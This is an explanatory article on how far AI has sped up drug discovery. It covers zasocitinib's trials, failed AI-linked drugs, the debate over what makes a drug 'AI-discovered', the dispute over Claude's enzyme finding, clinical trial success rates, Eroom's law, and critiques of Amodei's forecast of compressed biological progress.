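Zasocitinib is much closer to approval. It is a daily pill that blocks a protein called TYK2 to treat plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly, itchy patches of skin. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with the software company Schrödinger, and the Japanese drug company Takeda bought it for $4 billion.

BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* uses the common label "AI-designed" for Takeda's psoriasis pill, and Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* credits AI with the pill's close fit to TYK2. People at Nimbus, which discovered the drug, describe it differently. Keiper (2023), then Nimbus's chief executive, wrote that the company was founded on the idea of putting "computational chemistry in the primary position". Its head of research, Peter Tummino, said in September 2026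 that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound from 2020. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which quotes him, reports that Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds.

A physics-based simulation uses equations for how the atoms of a protein and a drug attract and repel each other to calculate how tightly the two will bind. A machine-learning model instead finds patterns in examples. The simulations are slow, so chemists can run them for a sample of compounds and train a model on the results to estimate the rest.

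AI helped design zasocitinib but played no part in choosing its target, the protein TYK2, so "discovered by AI" is not a fair description of the drug. Biologists already knew that TYK2 mattered in psoriasis, and in 2022 the FDA approved another pill that blocks it, Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib. The difficult part was making a molecule that blocks TYK2 without affecting closely related proteins.

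Zasocitinib worked in its two main phase 3 trials, however it is labelled. The trials had 693 and 1,108 patients (HealthDay, *AAD*, 2026) and compared the drug with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. Takeda (2026) reported these results after 16 weeks, with the first trial's figure listed first where there are two.

| Outcome | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 71.4%, 69.2% | 32.1%, 29.7% | 10.7%, 12.6% |
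| Complete clearance on a second scale | 33.4%, 25.2% | 2.9%, 4.3% | 0.7%, 1.1% |
| Any adverse event | 62.1% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Serious adverse event | 3.0% | 1.5% | Under 1% |

Most of the common adverse events were mild, such as colds and acne. Serious adverse events were at least three times as common as on placebo, but affected few patients. The large differences in skin clearance are hard to dispute, even though Takeda paid for the trials, because they were randomised and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

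Takeda has since tested zasocitinib directly against deucravacitinib in about 600 patients. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on the older drug, according to Takeda's *Zasocitinib Delivered Superior Efficacy Versus Deucravacitinib in New Phase 3 Head-to-Head Results* (2026). This is the best available evidence that careful computational design can produce a better drug for a known target. It doesn't prove that the design method made the difference, because another company's TYK2 drug has done about as well. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that more than 40% of patients on Alumis's envudeucitinib had completely clear skin after 24 weeks. At the same point, the figures for zasocitinib were 42.3% and 32.1% in its two trials, although comparisons between separate trials are unreliable.

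In September 2026 Takeda announced that the FDA had accepted its application and would review it faster than usual, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. The European Medicines Agency is also reviewing the drug. If they approve it, patients will have a better treatment for psoriasis but not a cure, since the patients whose improvement lasted in the trials were still taking the pill.

### REC-994 and other programmes that stopped

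Recursion, a Utah company, looks for drugs by photographing cells. Its best-known candidate, REC-994, was for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain and can cause seizures and strokes. Researchers at the University of Utah, including a future founder of Recursion, switched off a gene in human cells to imitate the disease. They treated the cells with about 2,100 existing compounds and used image-analysis software to find those that made the cells look healthy again. REC-994 was one of them, so the software found a possible new use for a known molecule.

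The compound also reduced the abnormal vessels in mice. Recursion then gave 62 patients one of two doses or a placebo for a year. In September 2024 it announced that the trial had met its main goal, which was safety, and that brain scans showed tentative signs of smaller lesions on the higher dose. Neither patients nor their doctors had noticed an improvement. The trend in the scans did not continue with longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

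The software found a compound that made diseased cells look normal, as intended, but that turned out to be a poor guide to whether patients would get better. AI can't solve this problem just by searching faster, because any flaw in the test researchers use it to optimise will also affect its results.

Earlier attempts had failed. In January 2020 Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo announced that DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, would be the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. They had designed it in under a year, compared with the usual four or five. Sumitomo dropped it after the first trial. BenevolentAI used its software to choose a target for treating eczema. In 2023 its cream, BEN-2293, proved safe but no better than a placebo at reducing itch or inflammation.

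Most drugs fail no matter who designs them, so a few failures prove little. But according to AJMC, the researchers behind rentosertib acknowledged that AI-discovered drugs had so far failed about as often as others in phase 2, which is usually the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients. If AI were already much better at choosing targets, more of its drugs should have passed.

### Whether an AI-discovered drug has been approved

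The tracker, which AIAIAI.FYI last checked on 18 November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. It covers only the United States and includes a note that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered".

| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess compounds for a known target | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
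| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Suggested the target and generated the molecule | Phase 3, with results expected in 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody for a known target | Phase 3, with results expected in 2028 or 2029 |
| REC-994 | Brain blood vessel disease | Found a new use for an old compound | Dropped in 2025 |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Helped to choose the target | Failed in phase 2a in 2023 |
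| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped to design the molecule | Dropped after phase 1 |

Under the strictest definition of an AI-designed drug, AI must find both the target and the molecule. Rentosertib is the only drug in the table with a good claim to meeting that definition, and it is years from approval. If AI only needs to have helped design the molecule, zasocitinib could become the first approved AI-designed drug within months.

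On a looser definition, it has already happened. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used its software to search existing drugs for a Covid-19 treatment and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. A British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients later found that it reduced deaths by about 13%, and the FDA approved it for Covid-19 in 2022. People seldom call baricitinib an AI-discovered drug because Eli Lilly was already selling it, but it has probably saved more lives than all the drugs in the table combined.

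The label "AI drug" can also be applied too broadly. If physics-based simulation counts as AI, the first AI drug was approved in the mid-1990s. It was the glaucoma drug dorzolamide, which chemists had designed with the help of computer models of a protein. A 2027 headline about the "first AI drug" will therefore mean little unless it specifies what the AI did.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

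Deciding how much credit AI deserves is harder still when a researcher has shared unpublished work with it. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a "novel enzyme system" in viruses that infect bacteria. Amodei wrote that the company suspected a new mechanism for editing genes. Within days a biologist in Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years and had told Claude about it.

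Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembled the one in CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Anthropic said an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for such an analysis.

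*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, gives an opposing account. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He and his colleagues used Claude for years to write code and draft papers, and he gave it drafts of his dissertation and of an article about the enzymes. He also says they had analysed the same viral RNA data that Anthropic's agents used and had shared their findings with Claude.

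Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that the company accepted that others had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed credit for noticing the repeats and proposing that they and the enzyme formed a system. Mestre says his group knew about the repeats more than a year earlier.

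There is good evidence that Mestre's group found the enzymes first. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting his work, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others had been discussing the enzymes with Mestre for years. The evidence that Claude used his work is much weaker. Mestre called the resemblance "striking" and doubted that the agents could have found such rare enzymes so quickly, but he admitted that coincidences happen. Anthropic has denied that Claude used his work, but outsiders can't verify this because the company has not published the exact prompts and they can't inspect its training data.

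If the denial is true, Claude took a day to independently reproduce a finding that specialists had made but not published. That would be impressive, but it would not be the first discovery of the system. That month, a mathematician who had been using OpenAI's models raised a similar question about the company's claimed proof. Such disputes will be hard to avoid as long as scientists discuss unpublished work with the same models that AI companies use for research. Mestre has begun moving his projects away from Claude.

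The dispute matters less for medicine than Amodei's announcement might suggest. Nobody knows what the enzymes do or has shown that they can edit genes. Anthropic had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal, and Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. The first CRISPR-based treatment won approval in 2023, 36 years after Japanese researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeating DNA.

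## Why a cure takes longer than a discovery

Most drugs reach patients faster than the 36 years CRISPR took, but even a drug that works typically spends about ten years in human trials and regulatory review. More than nine in ten candidates fail along the way. AI has so far mainly shortened the work before those trials. People who expect cures within a decade think it will shorten the trials as well, but their critics doubt it.

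### From target to approval

Researchers start with a target, usually a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists find a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and test it for effect and toxicity in cells and animals. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives an average of four to five years for this work, and another review, *AI in Drug Discovery*, gives three to six. Insilico took about 18 months for rentosertib.

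The company then tests the drug in people. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take small, rising doses while researchers watch for side effects and measure how long the drug stays in the body. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for the first signs that it helps. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Regulators then review the evidence.

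The table uses industry averages for 2011 to 2020, which cover 9,704 drug programmes. The last column follows 1,000 imaginary drugs that enter phase 1.

| Stage | Main question | Average time | Success rate | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe enough, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52% | 520 |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% | 151 |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large group, and with what side effects? | 3.3 years | 58% | 87 |
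| Review | Does the evidence justify approval? | 1.3 years | 91% | 80 |

The likelihood of approval is the product of the four rates, 0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91, or about 8%. BIO (2021), the American biotechnology industry's trade association, gives 7.9% before rounding and an average of 10.5 years to reach approval. Phase 2 has by far the lowest success rate, although phase 1 eliminates more drugs because every candidate enters it. "Success" only means that the company took the drug to the next stage, so a drug dropped for lack of money counts as a failure.

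A drug's odds of getting through clinical development have since fallen. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates of 47%, 28%, 55% and 92% for the successive stages in 2014 to 2023, which multiply to an overall rate of 6.7%.

If AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 52% to 85% and changed nothing else, the likelihood of approval would rise from 8% to about 13%. If AI also raised phase 2 success to 40%, the likelihood of approval would reach about 18%, and 1,000 candidates would produce about 180 approved drugs instead of 80. That would be a large improvement, but neither change would shorten the trials. At the average pace, a drug that enters phase 1 in December 2026 will win approval in mid-2037, after Hassabis's date for the end of disease. Cutting discovery from four and a half years to 18 months would take three years off a total of about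 fifteen.

Testing better drug candidates would also take more patients, because more drugs would reach phase 3. In this example, 340 would enter phase 3 instead of 151, and hospitals in many fields already struggle to recruit enough patients for trials.

### The first count of AI-discovered drugs

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published an early attempt to measure whether AI improves these odds. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. Their broad definition of "AI-discovered" covered new molecules and vaccines, existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and drugs aimed at a target that AI had found. It left out drugs that large pharmaceutical companies had discovered with their own AI.

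Of the 24 drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 (about 87%) had succeeded. Of the ten that had completed phase 2, four had succeeded.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, attributes the contrast to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems good at designing safe molecules that the body handles well. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI drugs did no better than others in that phase. This explanation is plausible and fits the failure of BenevolentAI's eczema cream, which was safe but did not help.

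Ten results are too few to support that conclusion, however. Four successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%. If AI made no difference and the true rate were the industry's 29%, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least four successes. If AI had doubled the rate to 58%, there would be about a one-in-five chance of four or fewer. The result is therefore compatible both with AI being useless at choosing targets and with it being extremely good at it. Whether 40% is ordinary also depends on the comparison, since some reviews put the historical rate at about 40% and others nearer 30%.

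The phase 1 result is harder to attribute to chance, because its interval, 68% to 97%, is entirely above the industry's 52%. But the companies may have chosen easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. On the other hand, comparing these trials with the average for all diseases may be unfair to AI, because about half were in cancer, and the same review puts a cancer drug's chance of getting through all three phases at under 5%.

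*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements, and companies are quicker to announce success than failure.

The count stops in 2023, so it misses later setbacks. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that Schrödinger halted the drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. Phase 2 results will show whether AI chooses better targets, once there are enough of them, but more phase 1 results will not. By the usual statistical standards, about 20 phase 2 results would probably reveal a doubling of the success rate, while telling a true rate of 40% from one of 29% would take about 140.

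### Eroom's law

Drug companies have made discovery much cheaper before without getting more drugs for their money. Scannell describes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* how DNA sequencing, chemical screening and computer-aided design improved between 1950 and 2010, in some cases as fast as computer chips. Over the same years, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of industry research fell about a hundredfold after adjusting for inflation. In 2012, he and his colleagues named this decline Eroom's law, using "Moore" spelled backwards. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, the number halved about every nine years.

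The number of new drugs did not fall. The FDA approved 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 and has approved roughly twice as many since, but research spending grew much faster. The abstract of the 2012 paper, which the French site cancer.fr (2011) reproduces, names four main causes:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem: a new drug must improve on all the good old ones, as if every new song had to beat the Beatles' back catalogue while people could play that catalogue almost free.
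- The "cautious regulator" problem: regulators tighten the rules after each safety scandal and seldom loosen them again.
- The "throw money at it" tendency: companies add staff and projects in the hope of getting ahead of competitors.
- The "basic research–brute force" bias: companies overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening will improve a drug's chances in patients.

In his later essay, Scannell puts most weight on the first cause and connects it to the fourth. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to around a tenth of what it was, and over 90% of American prescriptions are now for generics. Research money therefore moves to diseases that have no good cheap treatment, which tend to be the ones laboratories have no good test for. Tests on animals with a bacterial infection or high blood pressure predicted well what would work in people, so researchers found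 good drugs and then had little reason to keep using those animals. Researchers still use poor models of Alzheimer's disease and advanced cancer because nobody has found the drugs that would make those models unnecessary.

Scannell argues that the quality of the test used to screen drugs matters more than the number of molecules a company can test. If results in mice are a poor guide to results in people, testing a hundred times as many drugs on mice will mostly find more drugs that work in mice. He therefore expects AI to help only modestly in the near term, because it has helped most with chemistry, which was not the main obstacle.

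Eroom's law is a crude measure because it counts approvals regardless of how much good each drug does. A Covid vaccine counts the same as a cancer drug that adds two months of life. Scannell also reports a modest recovery since 2010, partly because genetics has made some rare diseases easier to model, though the newer drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients. If AI could predict results in patients better than animal tests do, it would remove the obstacle Scannell considers most important. Companies have had little reason to build better tests because competitors can copy the findings.

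### Amodei's case for a compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that "powerful AI" could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory work. The 5 to 10 years begin when such AI exists. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

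He accepts much of what sceptics say about AI that only analyses data, since it cannot make bad data good. He envisions a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells people or robots how to run them, and invents new methods. He estimates that major discoveries come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as gene sequencing, CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

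His reasons concern how past discoveries came about. A few researchers made a large share of them, often several each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general gene-editing tool. Many also began as small, poorly funded projects, so money was not the main constraint. Most do not depend on one another, so a million virtual biologists could pursue many at once. He does not predict a century of progress in a single year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments need the results of earlier ones.

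This argument relies on hindsight. We remember the neglected idea that became CRISPR and forget those that seemed just as promising and led nowhere, so ingenuity looks more reliable than it is. The prediction is still easy to test, because biologists will notice within a couple of years if AI multiplies major discoveries by ten.

Amodei blames much of the ten years of trials on weak drugs, since researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. The arithmetic supports him. If 40% of patients recover on a placebo, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to show reliably that a drug raises this to 45%, but only about 80 if the drug raises it to 70%. Regulators also have faster procedures for drugs with large effects, and researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. Better laboratory models or simulations could also reduce the number of failed attempts.

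His main example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which regulators cleared after about nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. If a very good drug takes about a year to be approved, a decade leaves ample time for a few rounds of trial and error, and many drugs can go through the process at once.

The Covid vaccines show that development doesn't have to take ten years, but they had unusual advantages. Scientists had worked on mRNA for decades, governments ordered doses before the trial results were in, and companies overlapped the trial phases. Covid was also spreading so fast that Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases within four months, only eight of them in the vaccine group. The US authorised their vaccine only for emergency use in December 2020 and fully approved it in August 2021.

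Amodei's timetable depends on how long clinical trials take. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, the deadline for his forecast would fall between 2032 and 2037. At today's average pace, a drug that entered phase 1 on the day the AI arrived would be approved in mid-2038.

### Diseases that take years to show a result

In a later interview, Amodei guessed that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replied in 2026, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, which makes older people's bones break easily. Researchers can imitate it in rats so well that 84% of its phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But those trials usually enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because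 researchers have to wait for enough people to break a bone. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials.

The osteoporosis example shows that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's point about large effects, since a trial of a drug that prevented nearly every fracture would need far fewer patients. But researchers would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group, and the equivalent wait for a drug against ageing might be decades.

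Researchers can shorten the wait by using a surrogate end point, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about, such as bone density for osteoporosis. Teslo reports that getting regulators to accept bone density took 12 years, mainly because the data belonged to many companies and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. AI could find candidate surrogates for other diseases, but researchers must still check them against what happens to patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a large trial found that more people died on the drugs than on a placebo.

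Slow trials also influence which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators usually accept early measurements for blood cancers. By the study's estimate, getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Even if AI produced good candidates for every disease, money would still go first to the diseases with quick trials.

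### Missing data from people

Teslo also objects that AI learns mostly from data on cells and animals, which predict human results poorly. AI would need far more data from human trials to predict a trial's result with near certainty, and these trials are slow. She recommends more small early trials, and notes that Australia lets most of them start once an ethics committee approves, without a separate review by the regulator. Industry leaders told her in informal interviews that this is about twice as fast as the process in the United States.

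In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty finds the same shortage at the level of single cells. Biologists often cannot predict whether a plant gene will work in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to copy the gene and insert it into the cells to find out, which takes up to a week. Ordering the DNA for a large new protein costs hundreds of dollars, and the price stopped falling around 2020.

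Amodei lists slow experiments and poor data among his own limiting factors, so the disagreement is mainly about how quickly AI could get round them. AI developers could test this fairly by publishing predictions of trial results before the trials finish. If their predictions became much more accurate than those of drug companies, Amodei's hope of fewer failed trials would look justified.

### Side effects and access

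Smaller trials find fewer side effects. In the 80-patient trial above, 40 people take the drug. If it causes a dangerous reaction in one person in 1,000, there is about a 4% chance that any of them will have it. Researchers would have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. Even the huge Covid trials were too small to reveal that mRNA vaccines occasionally inflame the heart, mostly in young men. Doctors discovered this after millions of people had been vaccinated.

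For a fatal disease, patients may reasonably accept that risk, and regulators can approve a drug and keep watching for problems. The same risk is harder to justify for a pill that healthy people would take for decades to prevent Alzheimer's disease. Better predictions of toxicity would help, but it would still take ten years to rule out a harm that appears only after that long. Deciding how much uncertainty to accept in the meantime is a value judgement, which a trial cannot settle.

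Amodei argues that medicine has a good record of getting existing treatments to people, though he concedes that wiping out infectious disease everywhere depends on poverty and inequality. That concession seems important, because tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year even though doctors have been able to cure most cases since the 1950s.

### What would count as curing all disease

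Amodei's list of expected advances has a different end point for almost every disease.

| Condition | What he expects | What he thinks might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Infections in places that lack the treatments |
| Cancer | 95% or more off both deaths and new cases | Rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention through embryo screening, and cures for most people who have one | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
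| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Damage in people who already have it |
| Diabetes, heart disease and others | "Improved treatment" | Not stated, though he thinks most are easier to solve than cancer or Alzheimer's |

Even if all of this came true, hospitals could still have many patients. He never claims that the list amounts to curing all disease, and he says he had no rigorous method for making it. The cancer figure is the easiest to check. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year and concludes that human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 87% in a hundred years and take 148 years to fall by 95%. To reach 95%, AI would therefore have to deliver more than the century of progress he describes.

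Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and the test of success was clear: there had to be no new cases. The last natural case was in 1977. Health workers searched for others for two years, and the World Health Organization declared the disease gone in 1980. The same test doesn't work for cancer or diabetes, because they arise within the body and new cases can develop in anyone. Success against them has to mean a low rate of illness or death, but there is no agreement on how low that rate must be.

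The list of diseases is not fixed either. Covid-19 appeared in 2019, and doctors disagree about whether ageing is a disease. If it is, curing all disease would also require something like longevity escape velocity. If not, people would still die of old age, and doctors would have to distinguish ageing from diseases such as heart failure. Forecasters could also measure progress by the number of diseases cured or the number of patients cured. There are several thousand rare diseases, so a company could cure most diseases without curing the most common causes of death.

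To be testable, a promise to end disease by 2035 would need a list of diseases, a measure such as deaths or years of healthy life, a threshold, and a population. It would also need to specify whether treatments must only exist by then or must have reached the people who need them. Hassabis has specified none of these, and neither did Chan and Zuckerberg.
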